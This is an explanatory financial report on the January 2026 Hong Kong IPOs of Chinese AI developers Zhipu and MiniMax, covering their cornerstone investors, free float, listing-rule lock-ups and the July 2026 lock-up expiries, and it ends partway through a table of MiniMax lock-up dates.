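# Cornerstone investors, free float and the July 2026 lock-up expiry at Zhipu and MiniMax

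## The two companies and their Hong Kong listings

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese companies that develop large AI models, which generate text, computer code or video. Each held its initial public offering (IPO) in Hong Kong in January 2026. Very few shares could trade in the following months because large investors had bought much of each offering on a promise to hold for six months, and most earlier shareholders could not sell either. By May, both share prices had multiplied. Well before the first selling bans expired in July 2026, analysts were asking how much of the rise came from the shortage of tradable shares.

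### The businesses and their losses

Zhipu is a Beijing-based spinoff from Tsinghua University. It listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology (stock code 2513), also goes by Z.ai, and had become Z.AI Co., Ltd. by its 2026 half-year results. Its models are called GLM. In 2025 it earned 74% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own servers and the rest by selling access over the internet, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Revenue rose 132% to RMB724 million (about US$105 million), and the loss for the year was RMB4.72 billion (about US$683 million), at the exchange rate Stockopedia used for the same results. Research and development cost more than four times revenue.

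Yan Junjie, a former executive at the AI company SenseTime, founded Shanghai-based MiniMax in early 2022. Two-thirds of its revenue comes from its own apps, including the video generator Hailuo AI and the chat apps Talkie and Xingye, and 73% of revenue comes from outside mainland China. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* puts revenue at US$79.0 million, up 159%, and the loss at US$1.87 billion.

US$1.59 billion of that loss was a non-cash charge. MiniMax's pre-listing investors held preferred shares, which the company had to record as debt under accounting rules. As MiniMax's valuation rose, the debt grew, and the company had to book the increase as a loss. The preferred shares converted into ordinary shares at the listing, which eliminated the debt. Excluding this charge, share-based pay and listing costs, MiniMax lost US$251 million. Zhipu's similarly adjusted loss was larger, at RMB3.18 billion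 (roughly US$460 million).

Neither company could pay for its research out of sales. Shortly before the listings, Osawa wrote in The Information that the IPO filings showed the hardship of smaller AI firms that have no older, profitable business to support them. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) lists computing power, model training and expansion abroad as uses for the money. Zhipu's need was more pressing. It ended 2025 with RMB2.26 billion in cash, less than nine months of adjusted losses at that year's rate. Its directors relied on the listing proceeds, a cash-flow forecast and RMB5.24 billion of unused bank facilities when they certified that the company could keep going for another twelve months. MiniMax had US$1.05 billion in cash and investments, enough to cover about four years of losses by the same rough measure. It planned to spend 70% of what it raised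 on research and development over five years.

Both businesses have grown quickly since. Z.AI Co., Ltd. (2026), in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, reported half-year revenue of RMB954 million, more than in all of 2025, 86.5% of it now from online access to its models. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows revenue of US$116.6 million, up 283% from a year earlier. Some of the enthusiasm for the shares therefore had a commercial basis, which makes the effect of their scarcity harder to isolate.

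### The offerings

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Shares sold, before over-allotment | about 37.4 million | about 29.2 million |
| Money raised, before over-allotment | HK$4.35 billion | US$619 million (about HK$4.8 billion) |
| First-day close | HK$131.50 (up 13%) | about HK$345 (up 109%) |

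Telecom Live's *China’s Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom* (2026) puts Zhipu's proceeds at HK$4.35 billion, while the company's accounts put them at HK$5.0 billion. The gap is 15%, the size of a full over-allotment option, which lets underwriters have the company issue up to 15% more shares at the offer price soon after listing. At HK$116.20 each, the larger sum corresponds to about 43 million shares.

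MiniMax planned to sell 25.4 million shares at HK$151 to HK$165 each. It also gave its banks a separate option to enlarge the offering by 15% before trading began, and the US$619 million it raised matches the larger share count. Bloomberg's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top* (2026) reported that the company chose the top of the range and planned to stop taking institutional orders a day early.

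Small investors had little chance of getting shares. MiniMax initially set aside 5% of the offering, 1.27 million shares, for the Hong Kong public. Orders came to 1,837 times that number, or about 2.3 billion shares, roughly seven times MiniMax's total. The smallest possible application was for 20 shares and cost HK$3,333. Only 2.81% of those applications succeeded, according to etnet, a Hong Kong financial data service.

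Zhipu's shares opened 3.3% up and at one point fell below the offer price before closing 13% higher, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). MiniMax opened 43% up the next day and, as Yu reported in *MiniMax shares double in Hong Kong debut after US$619m IPO*, closed at more than double its offer price. Zhipu gained another 21% that day. Caixin Global attributed investors' preference for MiniMax to its foreign revenue and the clearer uses for its technology. Both companies listed with only a small fraction of their shares tradable, so scarcity without demand does not explain why Zhipu rose 13% on its first day and MiniMax 109%.

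### One share's route to the market

MiniMax issued new shares, called offer shares, in its offering and sold them to investors for HK$165 each. It receives no money when those shares are later resold.

A company names its cornerstone investors in the prospectus and guarantees them shares at the offer price. In return, they agree to a lock-up, a ban on selling for a fixed period, here six months. Listing rules or company law can also impose lock-ups, and these bind many people who took no part in the offering, often including pre-IPO investors, who bought their shares before the company listed. MiniMax listed under Chapter 18C, the Hong Kong listing rules for specialist technology companies, which lock up the shares of founders and other key staff. The same rules require a company to have Pathfinder SIIs, sophisticated independent investors who put money in before the listing, and lock up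 their shares too. One of MiniMax's is miHoYo, the studio behind the video game Genshin Impact.

During the lock-up, the imaginary share stays in the cornerstone investor's account. It still counts towards the company's market value, which is the latest price multiplied by the number of all shares, but not towards the free float, the percentage of all shares that can trade now. The public float is a separate measure in the listing rules of how many shares belong to people unconnected with the company, so it can include locked shares. MiniMax has to keep at least 12% of its Class A shares (the listed kind) in public hands and reported that it had done so, although far fewer could trade.

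If the share had gone to a successful small applicant instead, its owner could have sold it on the morning of 9 January. The owner's broker might also have lent it to a short seller, someone who sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A short seller who borrows the share, sells it at HK$300 and buys it back at HK$200 keeps HK$100 minus the borrowing cost, which is the yearly fee for the loan as a percentage of the share's value. Short selling is the main way for people who do not own a share to act on the view that it is overpriced. They need a lender, and there are few lenders when most holders are under lock-up.

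From 9 July the cornerstone investor may sell its shares, but it doesn't have to. If it holds a million of them, selling them on the market one order at a time could take weeks and push the price down. It could sell faster through a placing, which is a sale to selected investors, usually below the market price. Companies also use placings to issue new shares. Directors can do this without a fresh shareholder vote if they hold a general mandate, which is advance permission to issue new shares up to a limit. For Zhipu and MiniMax, the limit is 20% of the shares already in issue. MiniMax used its mandate almost as soon as the first lock-ups ended. Its *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) records a sale, first announced on 10 July, of more shares than the company sold in its IPO.

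### A large value from a few trades

A company can have a high market value even when few of its shares can trade. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and sold 10 million of them in its IPO at HK$100 each, giving it a market value of HK$10 billion at that price. If cornerstone investors bought half of the offering, and their shares and those of all earlier holders are locked up, only 5 million shares can trade, a free float of 5%.

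One day, buyers want 50,000 shares, and the few owners willing to sell want at least HK$150 each. The trades are worth HK$7.5 million, but they raise the market value from HK$10 billion to HK$15 billion, because market value counts every share at the latest price, including the 95 million that nobody could have sold. Nobody has paid the extra HK$5 billion, and the holders could not collect it by all selling at once, because there would not be enough buyers at HK$150.

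Thin trading can also wipe billions off a company's market value if a handful of owners rush to sell on a day with few buyers. When the driving-software company Momenta (2026) listed in Hong Kong in July, it warned investors that a small number of trades could move its share price a long way because so much of its stock was in few hands.

The real companies look much like the invented one. Soon after the debuts, *MiniMax and Zhipu's stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China's AI ambitions* (Xu) valued MiniMax at US$14 billion and Zhipu at about US$9 billion. Investors in MiniMax's offering had paid US$619 million. About a quarter of MiniMax's shares are Class B shares, which belong to its founders and carry ten votes each. These shares count in full towards the company's market value but do not trade on the exchange unless their owners convert them.

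The price in this example comes from a small group of people and doesn't reflect the views of locked-up holders until they can trade. This doesn't show that the price is too high. Owners who are free to sell may hold out for HK$150 because the company is worth it, and some locked-up holders might also refuse to sell at that price.

### The claim about July

By mid-May 2026, MiniMax's shares had risen around 400% since their debut and Zhipu's around 860%, although analysts expected both companies to keep losing money through at least 2027. In a Bloomberg report of 14 May, *China’s hot, unprofitable AI stocks are hard to short until July*, Yu and Vishnoi cited HSBC's estimate that the free float was 5% of MiniMax's shares and 4% of Zhipu's. They reported that the scarcity premium, the part of a share price that exists because few shares, or few comparable companies, are available to buy, might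 end in July with the cornerstone investors' lock-ups. The last day of the lock-up was 7 July at Zhipu and 8 July at MiniMax. Both dates had been public since the listings, so investors who held tradable shares and believed the claim had good reason to sell before July.

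## How cornerstone investors bought into the two offerings

The lock-ups that ended in July 2026 came from contracts that cornerstone investors signed before either offering opened. Eleven investors committed about HK$3 billion to Zhipu, and 14 committed US$350 million to MiniMax. Each group took about two-thirds of the shares the company initially offered.

### From the first approach to the lock-up

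A company and its banks look for cornerstones while they are still deciding on a price. HKEX, which runs the Hong Kong stock exchange, explained in a December 2024 consultation paper that the highest valuation all the cornerstones will accept usually becomes the top of the price range in the prospectus. Before MiniMax launched its offering, The Edge Singapore reported that the cornerstones would include the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), Alibaba, IDG Capital, Perseverance Asset Management and Mirae Asset.

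Each investor then signs an agreement to invest a sum of money, and the final price determines how many shares it receives. *The Cornerstone Placing* (2024), a chapter of another company's Hong Kong prospectus, has typical terms. The investors agreed, subject to certain conditions, to buy as many shares as about US$219.8 million would buy at the offer price. MiniMax priced at the top of its range, where US$350 million bought about 16.5 million shares. At the bottom of the range, HK$151, the same sum would have bought about 18.0 million, so the higher price left about 1.5 million fewer shares under the cornerstone lock-up.

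MiniMax published its prospectus on 31 December 2025. Liao (2025), in *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*, reported that 14 cornerstone investors had committed about HK$2.7 billion in total. Other investors had about a week to order the remaining shares. Small investors applied through the public offering, while institutions told the banks how many shares they wanted and at what price, a process called bookbuilding. These institutional orders weren't binding until the company set the final price. The Edge Singapore reported more than 460 institutional bids and named Norges Bank Investment Management and Schroders among the buyers.

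According to MiniMax's formal notice of the offering, the company expected to fix the price by 7 January and publish the allotments by 8 January. The cornerstone investors had to pay in full before trading began on 9 January, and their six-month lock-up ran from that day.

### The exchange's conditions

Guaranteed shares are a privilege, and the listing rules require companies to treat investors fairly and equally, so HKEX sets conditions. A cornerstone investor must pay the offer price, have its investment disclosed in the prospectus and accept a lock-up of at least six months. It cannot have a representative on the company's board, and it must be independent of the company and its connected persons, a term that covers directors and large shareholders. It also cannot receive any benefit other than the guaranteed shares, whether through the main agreement or a side letter.

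In a guidance letter, HKEX (2013) gave examples of the benefits this last condition covers. A company's banks might waive the investor's brokerage commission or share their underwriting fees with it. The controlling shareholder might promise to buy the shares back later. The company might agree to put some of the proceeds into funds that the cornerstone manages, or someone might promise the investor shares in another IPO. HKEX objected that such deals mislead the public. Small investors see a well-known institution buying at the offer price and conclude that it considers the price fair, but an institution with a buy-back promise risks little if the price is too high. HKEX treats anyone who receives such a benefit as a pre-IPO investor, subject to other rules.

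The ban does not cover ordinary business dealings. A cornerstone investor may also be a major customer or supplier of the company, provided that they deal on market terms and the prospectus fully discloses the arrangement. This exception is relevant to Alibaba.

Hong Kong's regulations require the lock-up, which is unusual. HKEX found no such requirement in Australia, Singapore, the UK or the US. American companies sometimes name "anchor" investors in their prospectuses, but these investors are not guaranteed shares and are free to sell.

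### Who invested, and how much they took

Lei Diwang's *MiniMax receives IPO guidance* (2026) gives the amount each MiniMax cornerstone investor invested. The share counts below are calculated from those amounts and the HK$165 offer price.

| MiniMax cornerstone | US$ million | Shares (million, approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADIA (Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund) | 65 | 3.06 |
| Aspex Master Fund | 35 | 1.65 |
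| Boyu Capital | 35 | 1.65 |
| Janchor Funds | 35 | 1.65 |
| Alisoft China (Alibaba) | 30 | 1.41 |
| Perseverance Asset Management | 25 | 1.18 |
| Mirae Asset Securities | 20 | 0.94 |
| Taikang Life Insurance | 20 | 0.94 |
| Eastspring (Prudential) | 15 | 0.71 |
| Huitianfu Hong Kong | 15 | 0.71 |
| IDG Breyer Fund | 15 | 0.71 |
| Martis Fund (Eric Li) | 15 | 0.71 |
| MPC VII | 15 | 0.71 |
| E Fund Management | 10 | 0.47 |
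| **Total** | **350** | **16.50** |

MiniMax's cornerstone investors included a sovereign fund, insurers, fund managers, private-equity firms and one technology company. They had different reasons for holding the shares and presumably differed in their willingness to sell in July.

Zhipu's 11 cornerstone investors took 68.63% of the 37.4 million shares it first offered. MiniMax's took 65% of its initial offering, or 16.5 million of 25.4 million shares. Before trading began, MiniMax used its option to enlarge the sale to 29.2 million shares, which reduced the cornerstones' portion to 56.5%. It later issued another 4.4 million shares under the over-allotment option. Lei Diwang's total of about 33.58 million shares matches full use of both options.

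| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cornerstone investors | 11 | 14 |
| Amount committed | about HK$3 billion | about HK$2.72 billion |
| Largest investor | JSC International Investment Fund | ADIA |
| Shares bought | about 25.7 million | about 16.5 million |
| Part of the shares first offered | 68.63% | 65% |
| Part after full over-allotment | about 60% | 49% |

Cornerstones' shares therefore made up two-thirds of MiniMax's offering before the extra shares were added and half of it afterwards. The number of shares under their lock-up did not change. The extra shares went to other buyers, which increased the number that could trade.

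These are large portions by Hong Kong's past standards. Among 50 companies that listed in 2012, HKEX found that cornerstones took between 6% and 66% of the offering, compared with 9% to 76% in 2011. It observed that companies tend to rely more on cornerstones in difficult markets, but MiniMax's order book suggests that demand for AI shares was strong in January 2026.

The public's allocation further reduced the shares left for bookbuilding. On the scale for Chapter 18C companies in HKEX's 2024 paper, that allocation rises from 5% to at least 20% of the offering once orders reach 50 times the shares available. MiniMax's orders far exceeded that level. With 65% for cornerstones and 20% for the public, only 15% of the shares first offered would remain for institutions that bid in the ordinary way. The 8.2 million additional shares were for the international side of the offering and would have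 raised these institutions' portion to about 36% of the final total.

### Alibaba's several roles

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, invested its US$30 million through its subsidiary Alisoft China and bought 1.4 million shares. Before the listing it already held about 38 million MiniMax shares indirectly, or roughly 13.7% of the company. Because it bought only about 4% of the new shares, its stake fell to about 12.6% once MiniMax had issued all the shares in the offering. (Lei Diwang's figure of 12.52% after the IPO seems to count only the shares Alibaba held before the listing, as a percentage of the total under the smaller offering.) Alibaba held only 3.69% of the votes, on Lei Diwang's figures, because the founders have extra votes.

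A shareholder of this size does not look independent under the exchange's conditions, and MiniMax itself reports its dealings with Alibaba as connected transactions. But in a guidance letter updated in 2018 and since archived, HKEX allowed existing shareholders to take part in an IPO, on conditions, as either cornerstones or ordinary institutional buyers. HKEX (2023) dealt separately with existing shareholders of specialist technology companies when it settled the Chapter 18C rules. Alibaba was probably not the only MiniMax cornerstone that already held shares. Lei Diwang lists MPC VII with 2.54% of the company after the IPO, about ten times what its US$15 million would have bought.

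HKEX has also relaxed its restrictions on "double dipping", so cornerstones in offerings that meet a size test can now ask for more shares through bookbuilding. The cornerstone lock-up does not cover these additional shares or any that a cornerstone owned before the IPO. Alibaba held almost 40 million shares, of which the cornerstone lock-up covered 1.4 million.

As an existing shareholder, Alibaba had less reason than a newcomer to want a low offer price. Each extra HK$1 added about HK$38 million to the paper value of its older shares, while its US$30 million bought slightly fewer new ones. HKEX says that strategic investors in general also have non-financial reasons to support a listing and are more likely to accept the valuation a company proposes. The price rose steeply from earlier rounds, in which pre-IPO investors paid between US$1.69 a share in 2021 and US$15.14 in August 2025, according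 to MiniMax's draft listing document. The cornerstones paid about US$21.20, or 40% more than the August investors. But Alibaba could hardly have forced the price up by itself if the top of the range is the highest valuation that every cornerstone accepts, because ADIA and the fund managers on the list had no obvious reason to overpay.

Alibaba is also both a supplier to MiniMax and a customer of it. On 29 December 2025, two days before the prospectus, MiniMax signed one agreement to buy cloud services from Alibaba Cloud and another to sell it access to MiniMax's models. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) lists Alibaba's purchases as US$341,244 in 2025 and US$501,704 in the first half of 2026, the latter less than 0.5% of MiniMax's revenue for that period.

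The amounts may become more significant. In August 2026, MiniMax asked its shareholders to raise the annual limits on these sales:

| Year | Old limit (US$ million) | Proposed limit (US$ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 0.65 | 7.5 |
| 2027 | 1.0 | 22.0 |
| 2028 | 1.5 | 33.0 |

MiniMax cited the growing use of its models across Alibaba's software and media businesses as a reason, and it proposed higher limits for its cloud purchases at the same time. It said it charges Alibaba its standard rates. If so, the sales fit within the exception for customers and suppliers. MiniMax had disclosed the original limits in its prospectus.

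Alibaba's US$30 million is weaker evidence of MiniMax's quality than the same sum from an investor with no other ties to the company. MiniMax spends heavily on cloud services to train its models, so part of the money raised in the offering may return to Alibaba as fees. Alibaba might have wanted a well-funded cloud customer even if it had doubts about the share price. But it was also better informed than most buyers, because it already owned an eighth of MiniMax and, as a supplier, could see how the company's computing needs were growing.

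### Zhipu's largest cornerstone

Zhipu's largest cornerstone investor, JSC International Investment Fund SPC, is a segregated portfolio company, a legal form that lets one fund company run several portfolios with separate assets and investors. Two portfolios of the same SPC can belong to entirely different people, so an outsider can learn little from the name about who its investors are.

JSC had appeared in a Hong Kong IPO before. *The Cornerstone Placing* lists one of JSC's portfolios, Ning Bo Yong Ning Gao Xin SP, as a cornerstone investor in the October 2024 offering. Ningbo is a port city in eastern China, and "gao xin" is a common Chinese abbreviation for high technology that often appears in the names of development zones and the local state companies that invest in them. The name suggests that regional, possibly public, money was behind the 2024 investment, but this is a guess, and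 it would apply to Zhipu only if the same portfolio or backers were involved.

Who funds a cornerstone investor affects how soon it sells after a lock-up ends. A local government fund that wants to support a Chinese AI company may hold its shares for years, while a portfolio funded by private clients for a single deal may have to sell soon after the lock-up ends.

### The 2025 review

HKEX had reconsidered the cornerstone lock-up less than a year before the two listings. Its 2024 paper offered the market a choice between keeping the six-month lock-up and releasing half of the shares after three months. HKEX was worried about an overhang, the expectation that a large block of shares will soon come up for sale. It warned that share prices can swing when a big cornerstone lock-up ends, and more so if pre-IPO investors can start selling at the same time.

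HKEX's *Proposals to Optimise IPO Price Discovery and Open Market Requirements* (2025) records that 57% of the organisations that responded favoured the staggered release, while 89% of the individuals wanted to keep the six-month lock-up. Supporters of staggering expected it to spread out the selling, make more shares available for trading after three months, and attract funds that must be able to sell when their clients withdraw money. Opponents said investors would worry about two expiry dates instead of one. Many of them thought six months was fair in return for guaranteed shares and feared that a shorter wait would bring in short-term investors.

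HKEX found no consensus and kept the rule. Under a staggered release, about 12.8 million Zhipu shares and 8.3 million MiniMax shares would have become tradable in early April 2026, three months before the July expiry. Other buyers had received some 17.3 million shares in Zhipu's offering and 17.1 million in MiniMax's, so the supply of tradable offer shares would have grown by roughly three-quarters at Zhipu and half at MiniMax.

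HKEX also said it was leaving the lock-up unchanged because a new rule would reduce the overhang by leaving fewer shares for cornerstones. The rule requires companies to reserve for bookbuilding at least 40% of the shares initially offered, down from the 50% HKEX had first proposed. The law firm Bird & Bird calculated in *Hong Kong Stock Exchange Optimises IPO Price Discovery and Open Market Requirements* that cornerstones can now take at most 50% or 55% of an ordinary offering, depending on how the company treats public applications.

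The new rule took effect on 4 August 2025, but HKEX exempted Chapter 18C companies. These must instead place at least half of the shares with independent "price setting" investors, and cornerstones can count towards that half. HKEX reasoned that specialist technology companies are hard to value and that the existing requirement, designed for them, was already stricter. That requirement may be stricter about who buys, but it doesn't limit how many shares are locked up. MiniMax's 65% and Zhipu's 68.63% would both have broken the 40% rule. The safeguard that HKEX cited when it kept the six-month lock-up therefore didn't apply to the kind of offering where an overhang was likely to be largest.

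HKEX (2025) introduced a second safeguard, a minimum free float at listing, but it was weak for companies of this size. A company can meet the minimum with tradable shares worth HK$600 million. At MiniMax's offer price, that is 3.6 million shares, just over 1% of the company.

### The case for and against cornerstones

The main argument for cornerstone investors is that they make an IPO more certain to succeed. A company has to publish its plans, accounts and losses before it knows whether anyone will buy, and the offering can still fail if markets turn during the week of order-taking. MiniMax started taking orders with about 65% of the money already promised. Its cornerstone investors signed before anyone had seen the overwhelming demand that followed, and their commitments look unnecessary only in hindsight. Zhipu, which had less cash and a weaker debut, had more use for the protection.

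An unnamed firm that has advised listing companies argued in its *Response to the Consultation Paper* (2025) that cornerstone investors also need certainty about how many shares they will get, since they commit early and cannot sell for months. Some need internal approval for any change in the size of their investment and cannot get it two days before trading starts. The firm suggested a direct cap on cornerstones of 50% of an offering.

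Cornerstones may also reassure buyers who cannot examine an AI company's technology or forecasts themselves. ADIA, for example, committed US$65 million and agreed not to sell for six months. The lock-up makes such a commitment convincing, because an investor who could sell on the first morning would need only a brief rise in price to profit. By 29 May 2026, when MiniMax closed at HK$840, the cornerstones' shares were worth about five times what they had paid, but the lock-up still prevented them from selling any.

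Critics worry most about how the company sets its price. Cornerstones influence the top of the range, but they do not compete with one another for shares as bookbuilding investors do. When few shares are left for bookbuilding, institutions have less reason to study the company, and the price reflects fewer independent opinions. Some respondents to HKEX's consultation added that a very small bookbuilding portion is easier to manipulate. Small bookbuilding portions were fairly common before the reform. Of 730 IPOs on Hong Kong's main board between 2017 and 2023, 150 allocated less than half of the shares to bookbuilding.

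MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day, so they were probably priced too low. This seems to support the critics, but cornerstones were only part of the reason. MiniMax could not raise the price above its published range when demand proved strong, because HKEX had decided in 2025 against allowing companies to do so. Even the rejected proposal would have allowed only 10% more, or HK$181.50, far below the first-day close of about HK$345. MiniMax also might not have been able to sell its whole offering near that close. Zhipu gave cornerstones a slightly larger part of its offering and rose only 13% on its first day, so a big cornerstone allocation does not reliably lead to a badly underpriced share.

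The loss of tradable shares is easier to establish. Cornerstone investors took 16.5 million MiniMax shares out of the market for six months, almost as many as everyone else in the offering received. Without them, other institutions would have bought most of those shares and could have sold or lent them as the price rose, though some would have held them anyway.

The unnamed firm compared trading at two points for 153 of the Hong Kong companies that raised more than US$50 million between January 2020 and July 2024. It measured average daily trading in the first full month after listing and in the first full month after the cornerstone lock-up ended. Trading was higher after the lock-up at only 20 companies, and the median fell from US$8.3 million a day to US$1.6 million.

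The firm's comparison is weak evidence for its conclusion that a larger free float does not necessarily make a share easier to trade. New listings attract unusual attention in their first month, so trading would probably have faded by the seventh even without a lock-up. Comparing the months just before and just after the expiry would have been more informative, as would a control group of IPOs without cornerstone investors. The figures also measure turnover and do not directly show returns to shareholders.

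They do show how hard it can be for a large holder to sell. At US$1.6 million a day, selling a stake the size of ADIA's original US$65 million would take about 40 days of all trading in the shares. But trading volumes varied widely, and shares in the busiest company in the sample traded US$372 million a day after its lock-up.

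## Who was barred from selling, and until when

Cornerstone investors held less than 6% of each company. Most of the shares that could not trade in the first half of 2026 belonged to founders, staff and earlier investors, who were under separate bans with their own end dates. At Zhipu, all pre-listing shares stayed locked until January 2027. At MiniMax, many pre-listing shares became tradable in July along with the cornerstones' shares, partly because the company's regulatory status changed in March.

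### Where the bans came from

The cornerstones' lock-up is a term of their investment contracts. HKEX's Chapter 18C adds lock-ups for a specialist technology company's controlling shareholders, key persons (such as founders, executive directors and leading researchers) and pre-IPO investors, which in these two companies means the Pathfinder SIIs. If a company had revenue of at least HK$250 million in its latest audited year, it is a "Commercial Company", and the lock-up lasts 12 months for controlling shareholders and key persons and six months for Pathfinder SIIs. If it had less, it is "Pre-Commercial", and the periods are 24 and 12 months respectively.

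Chapter 18C does not lock up other pre-IPO investors, so a company and its banks may ask them to sign undertakings not to sell. No rule requires these undertakings, but they bind anyone who signs.

Chinese company law separately bars anyone from selling shares that existed before a company's listing until one year after trading starts. The law applies to companies established in mainland China, whoever the shareholders are.

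A holder under several bans can sell only after the last one expires. The bans also differ in who can lift them. MiniMax's pre-IPO investors gave their undertakings to the company and its lead banks, which could presumably agree to release someone early. Zhipu and its banks could not lift a ban set by statute.

### Why Zhipu released only its cornerstones

Knowledge Atlas Technology's *發售價及配發結果公告* (2026), the announcement of Zhipu's offer price and allotments, gives the last day of each holder's lock-up. It is 7 July 2026 for the 11 cornerstone investors and 7 January 2027 for the roughly 65 funds, companies and individuals that held shares before the listing. These earlier holders owned 402.8 million shares, or 91.5% of the company before the over-allotment option.

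The Pathfinder SIIs are the best test of whether Chinese law made the difference. Zhipu has two, the venture capital firm Legend Capital and the delivery company Meituan, which together hold 44.3 million shares. According to a footnote in the announcement, Chapter 18C barred them from selling only until 7 July 2026, but Chinese law bars all existing shareholders from selling for 12 months. Chinese law therefore held back these two investors' shares, which were 1.7 times as many as the cornerstones' lock-up released.

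Another 225 million shares belonged to investors with no Chapter 18C lock-up, including Tencent and Prosperity7, a venture fund of Saudi Aramco. Zhipu cites Chinese law as the reason these investors, too, could not sell until January. The founders and staff shareholding vehicles, with 133 million shares, were the only holders for whom that law made no difference, because Chapter 18C locked them up until the same day.

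MiniMax runs its business from Shanghai, but its listed parent is a Cayman Islands company, so the one-year bar does not apply to its shares. Its Pathfinder SIIs are the Shanghai studio miHoYo and the investment firm IDG, and their Chapter 18C lock-up ended in July. The shareholder's nationality does not matter here, since Prosperity7, a foreign investor in Zhipu, had to wait until January.

Zhipu's place of incorporation thus explains why only the cornerstones were released in July. The number of shares that would have been released without the statute is harder to know, because Zhipu's banks would probably have asked the other investors for voluntary undertakings, as MiniMax's did, and some of those might also have run past July.

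The one-year bar did not apply to the cornerstones because they bought new shares in the offering. Some had links to older holders, so closely related investors could have lock-ups that ended on different dates. Luster LightTech, a machine-vision company and a customer of Zhipu, held 1.5 million shares before the listing, and an affiliate bought another 334,800 as a cornerstone. The affiliate could sell its shares in July, but Luster LightTech's stayed locked until January.

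JSC, the largest cornerstone, was in a similar position. It bought its 12.0 million Zhipu shares through a portfolio called Qizhi SP, not the Ningbo-named portfolio in the 2024 offering, so the guess about regional money has little support here. Knowledge Atlas Technology describes JSC as a close associate of an existing minority shareholder. The largest recipient of shares in the offering held 33.2 million at listing, which implies that 21.2 million were older shares under the one-year bar.

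### Zhipu's unlisted shares

More than half of Zhipu's shares could not trade in Hong Kong even without a lock-up, because they were not H shares, the class of a mainland company's shares that is listed there. At the end of January 2026, Zhipu had 215.7 million H shares and 224.5 million unlisted shares, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026). All the shares sold in the offering were H shares. Shareholders from before the offering owned the other 178.3 million H shares and all of the unlisted shares.

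The owner of an unlisted share can sell it on the Hong Kong exchange only after the company converts it into an H share, which involves a filing with China's securities regulator. For example, *有關本招股章程及全球發售的資料* (2025), a section of another company's prospectus, reports that in January 2025 the regulator published a notice confirming that the company had completed its filing for the offering and for the conversion of some of its unlisted shares.

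The unlisted shares are concentrated among insiders. Zhipu's controlling group, its founders and their vehicles, had 133.0 million shares, but only 10.0 million were H shares. Co-founder Tang Jie's 26.8 million were all unlisted. Legend Capital, Meituan, Tencent and Prosperity7 had only H shares, so they will not need to convert any shares when the one-year bar ends.

A week before the July expiry, 李 (2026) reported in *千亿解禁压顶*, an article for the financial outlet Yicai, that staff and other holders with about 40% of Zhipu would be able to sell in stages from January 2027. The older holders own about 90% of the company in total. The 40% figure probably leaves out their unlisted shares and counts only their 178.3 million H shares, which are 40% of the company after the over-allotment option.

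A listing in mainland China might provide another way to sell those shares. Wu and Singh reported in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing* that Zhipu intends to issue A shares, which trade on mainland exchanges.

### MiniMax's voluntary undertakings

No statute barred MiniMax's existing shareholders from selling after the IPO, so the company relied on contracts. Every pre-IPO investor signed one of two versions of an undertaking not to sell, as did MiniMax Gene, the vehicle that holds shares for staff.

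Shareholders holding about 137 million shares, 48.92% of the pre-listing total, agreed not to sell for six months from the listing. Their lock-up ended on the same day as the cornerstone investors'.

Shareholders with another 20.34%, about 57 million shares, accepted a ban tied to Stock Connect, the trading link through which mainland investors buy Hong Kong shares. The ban would end on the 20th trading day after MiniMax joined the link, counting the day it joined, or nine months after the listing, about 8 October 2026, whichever came first. This was presumably meant to bring in mainland buyers before these holders could sell. 李 put MiniMax's tradable shares at under 6% of the company just before the July expiry. If that was right, this second group was still locked up then, because its shares alone made up 18% of the company.

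The founders' vehicles owned the remaining 30.74% of the pre-listing shares, and Chapter 18C locked those up. The three figures add up to 100%, so none of MiniMax's pre-listing shares could be sold on the first day. The cornerstone lock-up did not cover the MiniMax shares Alibaba held before the listing, so one of the two voluntary undertakings must have covered them.

### MiniMax becomes a Commercial Company

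MiniMax missed the revenue test by 5% when it applied to list. Its latest full audited year was then 2024, and its *2025年度報告* (2026), the Chinese edition of its annual report, shows revenue for that year of US$30.5 million, or about HK$237 million. The threshold was HK$250 million. MiniMax therefore listed as a Pre-Commercial Company, with the longer lock-ups and a "P" in its stock name to warn investors. Zhipu's 2024 revenue was above the threshold, so its holders had the shorter lock-ups from the start.

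MiniMax's revenue rose to roughly HK$615 million in 2025, more than twice the threshold, according to accounts published on 2 March 2026. The company applied to the exchange for a change of status and announced the approval on 13 March. Its stock name lost the "P" on 18 March.

After a change of status, the new lock-up ends on the date that would have applied if the company had listed as a Commercial Company, or on the 30th day after the announcement, whichever is later. The 30th day was 12 April 2026, before any of the Commercial Company dates, so the Commercial Company dates applied. MiniMax's *The Stock Exchange's Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company* (2026) lists the new dates and the holdings below. The original dates follow from the 24-month and 12-month periods in force at the listing.

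| MiniMax holder | Shares (million) | Part of company | Last locked day as set at listing | Last locked day after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yan Junjie, founder, through his vehicles | 79.1 | 25.22% | 8 January 2028 | 8 January 2027 |
| Yun Yeyi, co-founder, including her vehicle | 10.8 | 3.45% | 8 January 2028 | 8 January 2027 |
| Zhou Yucong, executive director | 1.0 | 0.32% | 8 January 2028 | 8 January 2027 |
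| Zhao Pengyu, executive director | 0.6 | 0.18% | 8 January 2028 | 8 January 2027 |
| miHoYo | 17.9 | 5.72% | 8 January 2027 | 8 July 2026 |
| IDG | 7.8 | 2.50% | 8 January 2027 | 8 July 2026 |

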